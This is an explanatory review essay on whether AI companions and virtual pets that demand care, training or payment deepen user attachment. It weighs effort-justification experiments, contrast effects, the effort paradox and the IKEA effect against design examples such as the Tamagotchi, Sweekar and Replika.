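# AI companions that demand effort from their users, and whether the effort deepens attachment

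## What effort-demanding companions are and why effort might deepen attachment

The Tamagotchi is a palm-sized electronic pet that the Japanese toy company Bandai launched on 23 November 1996. A creature hatched from an egg on the screen, and the device beeped at intervals through the day. The owner used three buttons to feed the creature, clean up after it, play with it, discipline it, give it medicine or turn off its light. Its care determined whether it grew into a well-mannered adult or a delinquent, as Smithsonian magazine's *Keeping Tamagotchi Alive* (2021) recounts, and it died if its owner ignored it. Japanese versions marked the death with a tombstone, while in American versions the pet returned to its home planet. Early owners could not pause the game, according to The Strong National Museum of Play, and in 1997 schools in China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United States banned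 the toy because it distracted children.

Bandai designed the Tamagotchi to be demanding. In Bandai Namco's *Join Us in Celebrating Tamagotchi's 30th Anniversary*, managing director Taro Tsuji explains that the lack of an on/off switch dissuades users from leaving their pets alone, and describes the brand's purpose as sharing the joy of "pouring hard work and love into nurturing". The company had shipped 100 million units by the end of July 2025. Some children held funerals for their pets, and a school psychologist in Manhattan told the *New York Times* in 1997 that the toy set off a real process of mourning. Others avoided the work by taking out the batteries or leaving the pet with their mother during tennis lessons. These stories show that children can come to care a good deal about a virtual pet, but not whether its demands are the reason. The toy was also cute, responsive, always at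 hand and very fashionable, and children who already loved it presumably fed it more.

AI has brought the idea back. About 60 makers of AI toys and companion robots exhibited at CES 2026, the Las Vegas electronics fair, according to Asia News Network's *Consumers warming to 'emotional' AI toys* (2026). One of them, the Shenzhen start-up Takway, showed Sweekar, an egg-shaped pocket pet that stores its owner's voice and a record of what they have done together. The owner has to keep it alive through its baby and teenage stages, after which neglect can no longer kill it, according to Engadget's *Sweekar turns the Tamagotchi into a physical AI pocket pet* (2026). Takway later described growth, in GamesBeat's *Sweekar is an AI pocket pet that grows up with you*, as something the owner earns. Feeding, talking to, cleaning and picking up the pet all generate experience points, and at each new level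 a small motor makes its body a few millimetres taller. Engadget reported that the pet becomes safe from neglect at Level 51 and GamesBeat at Level 30, so either the threshold has changed or one of the figures is wrong. Takway also says that it removed "streak counters and daily hooks", which seems hard to reconcile with a baby stage that needs "high-frequency care" and sensors that register how long the owner has been away.

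Other makers have made different choices about death. Beambox's Polly Pet, a chatting creature on a round screen that attaches to the back of a phone, may die if its owner ignores it, according to White (2026) in *A new pocket pal is born*. Meta's Waddle World, a journaling app with a pixelated pet that listens, has no death and no streaks. Dellinger (2026), in *Meta's Leaning Into Tamagotchis Because It Knows You're a Sucker for Engagement*, suspects that Meta still wants to build a routine that brings people back. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that even among the older toys, some well-raised Tamagotchis paired off with another and left home alive.

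### Kinds of effort demand

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for an ongoing social relationship, such as friendship or romance. Apps such as Replika, in which the user talks with a single humanlike character, are typical examples, while talking pets like Sweekar are borderline cases. An effort demand is any feature or message that makes developing or maintaining the relationship depend on the user's work, time, care or money.

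Care routines, such as the Tamagotchi's, require the user to keep feeding the companion, cleaning it and putting it to bed. With training and customising, the user has to make the companion before enjoying it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five widely used companion apps, found that Replika opens with a lengthy survey and gives its character a room to furnish, while Nomi has the user write a character into a series of text boxes. Demands for daily return tie progress to the calendar, as when the app Linky posts new tasks each day. Demands for emotional reassurance require the user to comfort the companion. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), based on interviews with 16 people about romances they had with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, describes characters that claimed to need the user's care. Payment includes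 subscriptions, in-app currency and outfits for the pet. Sacrifice covers whatever the user gives up or risks elsewhere, as when a pupil risked a scolding to feed a Tamagotchi under the desk.

One feature may make several of these demands at once. Feeding a Sweekar, for example, is both an act of care and a reason to come back tomorrow. For the psychology, it matters more whether users notice that they are working. Chen and Hiniker draw on earlier research into "relational labor", the messaging, liking and sharing that social platforms prompt among friends and relatives. Users often experience this work as ordinary upkeep of a relationship and overlook the design behind it. Someone who soothes an anxious chatbot at midnight may see their effort the same way, and the theory below depends partly on how people explain their own effort to themselves.

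### How work could raise the value of a companion

Cognitive dissonance theory, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, predicts that under certain conditions a product becomes more appealing because it is tiresome, although common sense suggests the opposite.

In cognitive dissonance theory, cognitions are pieces of knowledge or belief about the world, oneself or one's behaviour. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, defines two cognitions as inconsistent if they bear on each other and the opposite of one follows from the other. Holding both causes discomfort, called dissonance, which people try to relieve by changing a belief, the weight they give it, or what they do. Effort justification applies this idea to effort. A person who has worked or suffered for something and finds it poor can restore consistency by deciding that it is fairly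 good. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested the idea in 1959 by putting students through an embarrassing initiation into a dull discussion group.

Take a user who spends 20 minutes a day on a mediocre companion for 60 days. That makes 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. The user now holds two cognitions: "I have chosen to spend 20 hours on this, and much of it was a chore" and "this companion is not much good". From the second it would follow that a sensible person had not spent the 20 hours. The hours are gone and nobody can alter them, but the user still has four ways to ease the conflict:

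- The user can value the companion more. It has an odd sense of humour, perhaps, and it does remember things.
- The user can play down the effort. Twenty minutes is nothing, and most of them passed on the bus.
- The user can find another reason for it, such as practising Spanish or satisfying a curiosity about AI.
- The user can quit, which stops the hours from mounting up and may leave some regret about those already spent.

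Only the first of these responses could deepen attachment. A user who plays down the effort or finds another reason for it can still think the companion mediocre, and one who quits no longer has a companion. Buttlar and colleagues note that research on dissonance has mostly studied attitude change and paid less attention to other ways of reducing dissonance. This matters here because laboratory participants can often change little except a rating, whereas a user at home can delete the app. Quitting also distorts surveys of current users. If half of the people in the example quit in disgust and the other half talk themselves into fondness, a survey of those who remain will find that effort and affection go together, even though the demand for effort drove away as many people as it won over.

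The theory also predicts that the amount of effort matters. Suppose a second user has a version of the same companion that asks for only two minutes a day, or two hours over the 60 days. This user has less effort to justify, so they should end up valuing the companion less than the first user does. A theory that people simply like what rewards them would predict no such difference, and might well predict the reverse.

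Three conditions have to hold before any of this applies, and companion apps do not meet them automatically.

The effort has to be unpleasant, because if feeding the pet is fun, the fun explains the user's fondness and there is no conflict to resolve. Whether it feels like fun depends a lot on how the user thinks of the activity. *As artificial intelligence evolves, digital pets are making a comeback* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) quotes Judith Donath's book on online design, in which she observes that time spent with an artificial pet is entertainment if we think of the pet as a game, and care-taking, "an act of responsibility and altruism", if we think of it as an animal. The same 20 minutes could therefore be play for one owner and duty for another. Duty can also be pleasant, and Bandai sells roughly that experience.

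The person must also have chosen the effort freely, because someone who acted under orders can blame the orders. Researchers came to treat choice as essential in the 1960s, though a 2024 replication with almost 5,000 participants did not find the difference that choice should make. If the condition does hold, effort justification is a weaker explanation for the pushiest companions, because the more a user feels forced to log in, by guilt or by the prospect of a dead pet, the less they have to justify. Heavy pressure may well keep people using an app, but effort justification would not explain why.

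The effort also must not have an outside reward large enough to explain it. Festinger and James Carlsmith showed why in another 1959 experiment, in which they paid people to tell the next participant that a boring task had been interesting. Those who got $1 came to rate the task as more interesting. Those who got $20 did not change their minds, since the money was reason enough for the lie. Coins, prizes and unlockable features in a companion app may have the same effect as the $20, because a user can explain the effort by saying "I only did it for the free outfit" rather than by affection for the companion. Sweekar's rewards are harder to classify, because the new words and behaviour that the owner earns are part of the pet itself.

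### What counts as attachment

A user can think more highly of a companion without becoming attached to it. Attachment theory, which grew out of research on infants and their caregivers, sets a stricter standard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) uses four markers of attachment. Proximity maintenance is the lasting wish to stay close to someone. Separation distress is the sadness and longing that follow absence or loss. A safe haven is someone a person turns to for comfort when upset, and a secure base is someone whose support gives a person the confidence to do other things.

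De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though he grants that the evidence is weakest for the secure base. The most telling result concerns separation distress. Researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing the companion than at losing the others. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and expected to mourn only a pet more. These are forecasts by people who were still using the product, but the contrast is useful because mourning, unlike disappointment at losing something good, implies that the thing was irreplaceable.

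Proximity is a weaker sign of attachment when a companion demands effort. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, some at fixed times such as lunch or before bed. In an app that withholds progress from anyone who misses a day, users who felt nothing in particular for the companion would show the same pattern, so daily visits there may be compliance rather than attachment.

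Attachment is different from three states that resemble it from the outside. Liking is a favourable opinion. Habit is behaviour that a time or place triggers without much thought. Lock-in is staying because leaving would mean losing what one has put in, whether or not one likes the thing more. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the company deletes a user's companion overnight and provides a free replacement with the same level, outfits and abilities, who is equally good company but clearly someone else.

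| State | What keeps the user there | Likely response to the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The companion is enjoyable | Content, since the new one is as enjoyable |
| Habit | It is the usual time of day | Carries on much as before |
| Lock-in | Leaving would waste the investment | Relieved that the progress is safe |
| Attachment | This particular companion matters | Misses the old one and wants it back |

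Something close to this happened when Replika's maker removed a feature for erotic role-play, and users on Reddit wrote that they had lost the companion's whole personality. De Freitas reports that those who had described it as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its former state. The states do mix, however. A child crying over a dead Tamagotchi in 1997 may have missed the creature or resented losing twelve days' work, and probably could not have said which.

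### The claims to test

The idea that companion makers bind their users through effort combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

Effort can deepen attachment to a companion only if the product demands it, and many companions appeal to people because they demand little. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, found that they became more invested partly because the companion was always available and "demanded minimal effort". This is a serious difficulty for the idea that effort deepens attachment, because strong bonds can form with little effort, and a designer who adds chores may spoil what attracted users.

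The effort must also increase attachment. A correlation between hours and fondness cannot establish this, because fondness also leads users to put in more hours. A clean test would randomly assign people to a more or less demanding version of the same companion, count those who quit, and measure the four markers rather than only how much people like it.

Effort justification explains the attachment only if dissonance causes it. People may instead value a companion because they made it themselves (the IKEA effect), because it feels like theirs (psychological ownership), or, on De Freitas's account, because its apparent distress engages the motives that lead people to protect the vulnerable. Effort justification requires the work to be unpleasant and poorly rewarded, which pride in a character one enjoyed building does not.

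Last, the result has to wrong the user. Rauh and colleagues define a dark pattern as an interface that manipulates choices or information in a way that benefits the designer and harms the user's welfare, regardless of the designer's intent. Work that deepens a bond doesn't necessarily fit this definition. Bandai has advertised the hard work for years, and many buyers want it. The user with the mediocre companion is in a different position if the 20 hours are the only reason for the new affection and that affection is why the user renews the subscription.

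## The 1959 initiation experiment and later tests of it

People who go through an ordeal to join a club often think highly of the club. Aronson and Mills pointed out in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* that this may be because a harsh initiation puts off all but the keenest applicants. To test whether the ordeal itself raises liking, they had to choose at random who went through it.

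### The embarrassment test

Their participants were 63 college women. Thirty-three had volunteered for discussions on the psychology of sex, and 30 were psychology students who had chosen the discussions over several other experiments. Each woman came alone, and the experimenter told her that she was replacing a member of a group that had been meeting for several weeks. The experimenter also said that the members sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom because people find sex easier to discuss when nobody is staring at them.

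A third of the women joined at once. The others first had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading aloud to a male experimenter, who watched for blushing and hesitation. In the severe condition, a woman read 12 obscene words and two vivid sex scenes from contemporary novels. In the mild condition, she read five words such as "virgin" and "petting". The experimenter stressed that the test was voluntary but that they couldn't join without taking it. One woman declined, and everyone else passed.

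The group did not exist, and the discussion each woman heard through her headphones was a recording. The experimenter told her that she could only listen that day because she had not read the assigned book, *Sexual Behavior in Animals*. The three students on the recording mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. Aronson and Mills had made it "as dull and banal as possible" because dissonance theory predicts that people will change their minds about a group only if it gives them something to regret. They also told the women that the existing members had joined before the test was introduced. Otherwise a woman might have liked the members for having gone through the same test, which would have been a different effect from dissonance.

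Each woman then rated the discussion on nine scales and its participants on eight, scoring each scale from 0 to 15. These are the mean total scores.

| Initiation | Discussion (out of 135) | Participants (out of 120) | Total (out of 255) | Standard deviation of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 89.9 | 166.7 | 21.6 |
| Mild | 81.8 | 89.3 | 171.1 | 34.0 |
| Severe | 97.6 | 97.7 | 195.3 | 31.9 |

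The first row contains an error, because 80.2 and 89.9 add up to 170.1. Even with this higher total, the score for the women with no initiation is significantly lower than the score for those with the severe one.

The severe group's total was 24.2 points above the mild group's, or about 1.4 points on each scale. The mild group and the group with no initiation hardly differed. Aronson and Mills took this to mean that an initiation has an effect only if it is too unpleasant for people to play down, and that saying "petting" to a stranger was not unpleasant enough.

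Two details in the ratings make the result a weaker model for companions. Opinions of the discussion rose more than opinions of the people in it, which are the closer measure of liking somebody. The difference between the severe and mild groups in their opinions of the people was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Aronson and Mills suggested that students hesitate to criticise other students, or that it was the boring discussion they needed to justify. The women with no initiation also gave the discussion an average of 8.9 out of 15, above the midpoint, so they may not have found it as worthless as the researchers intended.

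### How much 63 people can show

The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean, was about 33 points in the severe and mild groups, so the difference of 24.2 points is roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Because each group had only 21 people, the 95% confidence interval is wide. It runs from about 3 to 45 points, or 0.1 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

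An experiment's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two groups of 21, the smallest true difference that gives 80% power is

(2.02 + 0.85) × √(2/21) ≈ 0.89 standard deviations.

Here 2.02 is the threshold the test statistic must pass, 0.85 is the margin needed to pass it four times out of five, and √(2/21) is the standard error of the difference. Few effects in social psychology are that big. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, the experiment would have had about a 35% chance of detecting it, and Aronson and Mills would have needed 64 women per group for an 80% chance.

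Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With groups of 21, a difference has to exceed about 0.62 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a true effect of 0.3 would reach significance only if the measured difference were at least twice as large. The 1959 result may well be real, but it is a poor guide to the effect's size. A failure to repeat it with equally small groups is weak evidence against it, because groups that small can easily miss a real effect.

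The women also gave their ratings minutes after the initiation, and they were rating people they had heard once and never met. The ratings measured liking and none of the four markers of attachment.

### Shocks, sums and rewards

The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) lists several possible explanations for the 1959 result besides embarrassment at reading a sex scene aloud. The reading may have aroused the women or made them curious about the group. Women who had expected an awkward discussion may have been relieved to hear a boring one. They may have been pleased to pass the test. The discussion may also have seemed pleasant simply because it followed something unpleasant.

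Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson tried to rule out these possibilities in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). They replaced the obscene reading with electric shocks to remove anything sexual that might arouse or intrigue participants. Half of the participants believed they were being screened for a discussion club, supposedly to weed out people who would get too emotional in a discussion, and the other half believed they were in a psychology experiment. Participants sat through a spray of perfume from the ceiling, a series of modern paintings and the sound of a shoot-out from *Billy the Kid*, followed by three shocks 15 seconds apart. In each half, some people received weak shocks, and others received shocks that most of them called extremely unpleasant. Everyone then heard a worthless recorded discussion about cheating in college.

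The British Psychological Society reports that people who had received the stronger shocks rated both the discussion and the group higher if they thought they were joining the club, but not if they thought they were in an experiment. This comparison is the best evidence in the literature that suffering to get something raises liking. Both sets of participants felt the same pain, and presumably the same relief when it stopped, but only the would-be members had endured it to get into the group. Gerard and Mathewson also told some participants that they had passed the screening, and these people liked the group less, which counts against the idea that pleasure at succeeding explains the higher ratings.

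Schopler and Bateson ran another version of the experiment in 1962 and got a conflicting result. According to *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (Lodewijkx and Syroit, 2001), the people who felt most embarrassed by the severe initiation rated the group lower than those who felt less embarrassed. Dissonance theory predicts the opposite, since the most embarrassed had the most to justify. But the experimenters didn't assign people their level of embarrassment, and people who are easily embarrassed may dislike a discussion group for other reasons.

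Opsincs (1970), then a master's student, tested plain exertion in *A Reformulation of Cognitive Dissonance* by having people follow a moving target for one, five or ten trials of 45 seconds each. Doing more trials did not lead people to rate the task more highly, but being told that they had done well compared with invented norms did. The test was somewhat unfair to effort justification, because participants rated the work itself rather than anything they had gained by it. The result is still relevant to companion design, since an app that sets tedious tasks usually praises its users for finishing them.

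Kamau (2012), in *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, used the 1959 design with 70 participants and rewarded about half of them simply for completing a severe or mild initiation. Like the $20 in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, a reward should leave people with less to justify, so dissonance theory predicts that people who had a severe initiation and no reward will identify most strongly with the group. But the severe initiation produced no more identification than the mild one, and ratings of the discussion did not differ significantly. Participants who had a mild initiation and a reward stood out from the rest. After a severe initiation, the reward made no difference.

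The British Psychological Society dismisses this as a test of the original finding because Kamau's initiation was a set of subtraction problems, which hardly resemble an ordeal. The sample was also small for four conditions. Only the unrewarded participants, perhaps 17 or 18 in each group, correspond to the women of 1959. With groups that small, the true difference between them would have to be almost a full standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Still, subtraction problems are much closer than electric shocks to the chores in a companion app. If subtraction is too mild to make people feel any need to justify their effort, tapping a button to feed a digital pet may be too mild as well.

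### Initiations outside the laboratory

Real groups can impose ordeals that no ethics committee would approve for an experiment. Lodewijkx and Syroit compared two Dutch student organisations. One sent more than 200 female newcomers to a campsite for about a week. They wore identical bag-like clothes, answered to new names, dug ditches, slept little and stood through roll-calls of up to four hours. For another week and a half they attended evening gatherings where senior members might humiliate them in front of everyone. The other organisation took 47 men and women camping, let them keep their names and watches, and held no such evenings.

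On scales from 1 to 5, newcomers to the severe organisation scored about 3.1 for depressed mood, against 2.3 in the mild one. Yet they did not like their group more. Lodewijkx and Syroit drew two random samples of 46 from the severe organisation and measured attraction to the group shortly before full membership. The samples averaged 3.96 and 4.16, compared with 4.12 in the mild organisation. Attraction had grown in both organisations since the first week. People who chatted and joked more with other newcomers liked the group somewhat more, while people in a depressed mood liked it less.

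The two organisations differed in much besides severity, including size, politics and the presence of men, and students had chosen which to join. Those differences could have masked a real effect of suffering. But the most obvious bias favours the severe organisation. If harsh clubs attract the keenest applicants, as Aronson and Mills suspected, it should have had an advantage from the start. It also lost 18 of its 220 recruits by the end of the first week, and those who left presumably liked it less than those who stayed.

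In a 2022 study, the anthropologist Aldo Cimino and the organisational psychologist Benjamin Thomas followed six successive groups of inductees at an unnamed American fraternity. The inductees filled out anonymous surveys at five points during an induction of about ten weeks, according to Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing Co-Authored by Kent State Researcher*. They reported how harsh the induction was and, separately, how much fun it was. The researchers also measured solidarity, the sense of belonging and dedication, in seven ways, so that critics could not say they had picked the wrong kind.

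Inductees grew closer to one another and to the fraternity over the ten weeks, but harshness explained little of the increase. Cimino told the University of Texas student newspaper that severity had slight positive links with solidarity, but that the link between fun and solidarity "dwarfed" them (Mahapatra, 2022, *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*).

The researchers did not randomly assign the harshness or the fun, so the surveys cannot show that fun caused the solidarity. Inductees who already loved the fraternity may have enjoyed its parties more. All the groups also came from one fraternity, and Cimino himself says that the study is not definitive. But it has clear advantages over the laboratory work as evidence about bonds, because the members knew each other, the hardship was real and the researchers repeated their surveys over a period of weeks.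 If effort justification were a powerful source of attachment, its effect should have been easy to see in this study.

Cimino suggests that harsh initiations may also serve to drive out people who are not very committed, as chores may do in a companion app. *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?* (Cimino and Thomas, 2026) calls the rigorous evidence "minimal" for the main theories of hazing, including the theory that it builds solidarity.

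### Contrast, with pigeons

Thomas Zentall, a psychologist at the University of Kentucky, thinks that effort can make a reward more attractive without self-justification. His main evidence comes from pigeons. In *"Work ethic" in pigeons*, Zentall and Clement trained birds to make 20 responses to obtain one signal and a single response to obtain another. Both signals led to equal rewards. When the birds later chose between the signals, they preferred the one that had required 20 responses.

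Wounded self-respect is unlikely to explain the effect of effort on pigeons. In *Justification of Effort by Humans and Pigeons*, Zentall proposes a simpler mechanism, contrast, in which a reward gains value from the difference between it and whatever came just before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a bird's state is 0 after one peck and −3 after 20 tiring pecks, and that the signal for food lifts it to 5 in either case. The improvement is 5 after the easy task and 8 after the hard one, so the bird comes to prefer the signal that followed the hard task. If contrast is the cause, anything unpleasant should have this effect, even if it involves no work, which dissonance theory does not obviously predict. Zentall reports that pigeons also prefer signals that follow a longer delay, or the absence of food on trials when they might have had some.

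Alessandri, Darcheville and Zentall studied children in *Cognitive dissonance in children*, and Zentall reports that both children and adults show the same preference in comparable tasks. However, another laboratory reported in 2007 that it could not reproduce the effect in pigeons.

Harmon-Jones (2017) objected that Zentall had misdescribed the theory he wanted to replace. Zentall had written as if the conflict were between a belief in avoiding work and the fact of having worked, but Aronson and Mills had described a conflict between having suffered for a group and knowing that the group had faults. The pigeons' food had no particular fault to conflict with the effort of getting it, so dissonance theory in its original form makes no prediction about them. The pigeon experiments show that contrast can produce the same pattern as effort justification, but not that it did so in the women in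 the 1959 experiment.

In Gerard and Mathewson's experiment, some participants heard the same dull recording after the same strong shocks, but believed that they were in a psychology experiment. If contrast were the whole explanation, the recording should have sounded better to them too, and apparently it did not. Contrast may still contribute in everyday life, where an unpleasant task often comes immediately before a pleasant moment.

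An AI companion could easily create that sequence. Suppose an owner spends ten tedious minutes cleaning and feeding a digital pet, which then greets them with delight. Contrast would make the greeting more enjoyable even if the owner felt forced to do the chores or did them for coins, either of which should weaken effort justification. But contrast would give the owner no reason to think better of the pet's faults. It also depends on timing, so a greeting the next morning should benefit much less.

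### Whether the effort works

Economists and neuroscientists usually treat effort as something people try to avoid. In experiments on effort discounting, people value a reward less if they have to work harder for it, which is the reverse of effort justification. Harmon-Jones and colleagues tried to reconcile the two findings in *Does effort increase or decrease reward valuation?* (2024). They suspected that the difference depended on perceived control, meaning whether people believe their actions affect whether they get the reward.

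Harmon-Jones and colleagues measured the Reward Positivity, a brief electrical response that electrodes on the scalp pick up a fraction of a second after someone learns the outcome of a task. Researchers use it as a sign of how much the person values a reward. The team varied both effort and perceived control. High effort led to a larger response than low effort when participants felt that they had high control, but to a smaller one when they felt that they had little control.

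Control here means influence over whether the work succeeds, whereas free choice in dissonance theory means deciding whether to take it on. A user who freely decides to look after a companion whose moods change at random has choice but no control. Feeding a pet that reliably grows with every meal gives a user control, even if they feel obliged to do it. If the 2024 result extends to companions, effort should add more value with the growing pet than with the moody companion. It is very uncertain whether it does extend, because a momentary response to an outcome in a laboratory is very different from missing someone.

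Other experiments have found less evidence that effort makes rewards more valuable. In *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation*, which used the same brain measure, assigning people to a harder task did not significantly change their response to the reward. Within the high-effort group, those who felt they had worked harder showed a larger response, but this is only a correlation. The harder task may not have been hard enough, since participants rated its difficulty at 4.56 on average, against 3.70 for the easier one. In *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, researchers measured the physical force people exerted to obtain items and found no consistent effect on how much they valued them. The researchers cautioned against reading too much into this result because they had set the amount of force themselves, so participants could infer little from it about how much they wanted the item.

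### The effort paradox

People generally avoid effort, yet they sometimes seek it out and value results more when they took effort. Psychologists call this the effort paradox. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people from 29 countries had rated tasks, including equipment tests and virtual reality exercises. The more mental effort a task took, the worse people tended to feel. This was true for nearly all the kinds of people and tasks they compared, although the link was somewhat weaker in studies from Asia.

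So the first condition for effort justification, that the work is unpleasant, may be easier to meet than the examples of chess players and Tamagotchi owners suggest. But David and colleagues reviewed how effort feels while people are making it, which does not show whether they later value what they worked for.

Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025) address that question more directly in *Effort paradox redux*. They accept that effort can increase the value of rewards and activities, and give several possible reasons, including cognitive dissonance, cultural learning (many societies and religions praise hard work) and learned industriousness, in which effort becomes rewarding because it has so often led to rewards. In a 1979 experiment that David and colleagues describe, five rats had to run back and forth in an alley five times for each reward, and five others only once. The rats with the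 longer run later worked harder at a different task, pressing a lever.

Dissonance should have its greatest effect when the companion is disappointing. Learned industriousness instead requires a companion that reliably rewards effort, and it would make the user more willing to work in general rather than more attached to one character. Cultural learning might make users proud of caring for the companion without changing their opinion of it.

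Inzlicht and colleagues also leave open how much of the paradox is real. People may enjoy the outcome and mistakenly credit the effort. They may seek effort only when it brings larger rewards, in which case they are maximising reward and there is no paradox. Or valuing effort may have a function, because it offsets the tendency to avoid work, so that an animal neither does too little nor exhausts itself. If either of the first two explanations is right, adding chores to an AI companion without improving what users get from it would only take up their time.

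None of this gives a precise estimate of effort justification. The British Psychological Society judged in 2015 that psychologists still depended heavily on the experiments of 1959 and 1966, because ethical rules prevent anyone from repeating such ordeals. Two much larger projects have since tested related ideas, but neither measured whether people come to like something more because they suffered for it. David and colleagues combined studies of how effort feels, and the 2024 replication in 39 laboratories tested induced compliance, in which people argue against their own view.

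The initiations, which involved reading obscene words or receiving shocks, also had no effect on the group that people were joining. Users who train a companion or write its personality, however, change the thing they will later judge, so the IKEA effect is relevant.

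## The IKEA effect and companions that users build or train

People often value an object more if they have put it together themselves, even if it is no better than a ready-made one. Researchers call this the IKEA effect, after the furniture company whose products arrive in pieces. A companion that someone has written or trained may also suit them better, so researchers have to separate the value of having done the work from the value of getting what they wanted.

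### Boxes, frogs and Lego

In an experiment with 52 students, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, had some students assemble a plain black IKEA storage box and others inspect one that was already assembled. Each student then named the most they would pay for the box. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. A low bid could lose a student the box but couldn't lower the price, so students had good reason to bid what the box was worth to them.

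Builders bid an average of $0.78 for the box, 63% more than the $0.48 non-builders bid. They also liked it more, rating it 3.8 out of 7 against 2.5. The difference in bids is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about $0.02 to $0.58. The researchers chose a dull, standard box because nobody could adapt it to their own taste or show it off to friends.

In the second experiment, which had 106 participants, people who folded origami frogs and cranes bid an average of 23 cents for their own work. Other people bid 5 cents for the same origami and 27 cents for origami made by experienced folders. When 14 more students folded cranes, they bid 19 cents for their own and guessed that the average student would bid 21 cents. This suggests that they thought others would see the same value, and weren't simply bidding to keep work they knew was poor.

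The third experiment used Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. The 118 participants worked in pairs, and each person bid on their own set and their partner's. People who built their set bid $0.84 for it and $0.42 for their partner's. Those who received a ready-made set bid $0.32 and $0.26. A third group, who built their set and then took it apart, bid $0.43 and $0.29, a difference that was not statistically significant. This group did the most work and handled the pieces the longest, so neither effort nor touch alone can explain the builders' high bids.

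In the last experiment, 39 people assembled storage boxes, but some had to stop two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average for their box, and those who stopped early bid $0.59, although they had all the parts and could easily have finished the box at home. Norton and colleagues concluded that labour leads to love only when people complete the task. However, nobody in this experiment received a ready-made box, so the results show that finishing adds value but not whether unfinished work adds any.

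### Repeating the effect

Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, tested the effect on 103 German students with loom bands, bracelets woven from small rubber bands. A beginner needs about 20 minutes to make one. Barth (2019), in *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior*, reports that students who made a bracelet bid €1.65 on average, while those who chose a ready-made one and wrote an essay about it bid €0.29. Each of these two groups had 19 people.

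The effect also appears in young children. In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood had children stick eyes and other foam pieces onto a monster to match a finished example. Five- and six-year-olds raised their opinion of the monster they had built more than their opinion of an identical one. Drawing a monster or using one as a counter in a board game did not have this effect. The researchers found no clear sign of it in three- and four-year-olds.

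In a later experiment, Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser tested 128 children in Bristol, England, and Pune, India, and registered their analysis plan in advance. According to *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, children in both cities valued their own monster above the copy, whether they had built it alone or with a classmate. This is encouraging for applying the effect to AI companions, where the user supplies only a small part of the finished character, although sharing the work with a classmate is very different from adding a few paragraphs to a company's language model.

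Walasek, Rakow and Matthews, in *When does construction enhance product value?*, got a less favourable result. In three experiments with 476 people in total, some participants assembled a science kit, a Lego animal or a wooden butterfly, and learned only afterwards whether they owned it. Owners who had built the science kit demanded a median price at least 56% higher than people in any other condition. Non-owners who had built the kit valued it no more than non-owners who had not. The butterfly experiment produced the same pattern. The Lego experiment showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

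This conflicts with the original experiments, in which builders bid more for things they did not yet own. Walasek and colleagues suggest that their participants may have expected to keep what they built and been annoyed to learn otherwise. They also point out that much of the fun of Lego is in building it, so someone who has already built a set has already had part of what they would be paying for. Similarly, a user of a companion app may love inventing characters but have little interest in talking to them afterwards.

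### Why making something raises its value

If effort justification caused the IKEA effect, people should value an object more the harder they worked on it. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood tested this with another 128 children, who attached either ten pieces to a monster or only the last five. The children then divided gold coins between pairs of toys to show how much each was worth. Those who attached ten pieces did not value their monster more than those who attached five. Some children had to swap their monster for a different one as a reward for their work. Effort justification predicts that this reward should gain value too. Valuations tended to rise less among these children than among those who kept what they had made, though the difference was not quite significant.

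This is evidence against effort justification, though not strong evidence. Sticking eyes on a monster is fun and takes about a minute and a half, so the children had little to justify in either version. The Lego result is harder to reconcile with the theory. People who built a set and took it apart had the most pointless work to justify, yet they valued their set much less than those who left it standing.

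Making the work more unpleasant does not seem to help either. In *The truth about the IKEA effect*, a University of Manitoba thesis, Assadi (2014) argues that, contrary to dissonance theory, labour lowers the value of the result when it threatens a person's resources and the outcome falls short of expectations.

Mochon, Norton and Ariely favour pride in one's competence as the explanation for the IKEA effect. In the first experiment of *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (2012), people who built a Lego car bid $1.20 for it, while people given a ready-made one bid $0.57. Builders were also prouder of the car and keener to show it off, and these feelings statistically accounted for much of the difference in bids. In the second experiment, some participants first wrote about the value that mattered most to them, an exercise psychologists use to make people feel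 secure about themselves. Among these participants, builders did not bid more than non-builders for a storage box. In the third, 58% of people who had just struggled with hard maths problems wanted to assemble a bookcase themselves, compared with 33% of the other participants.

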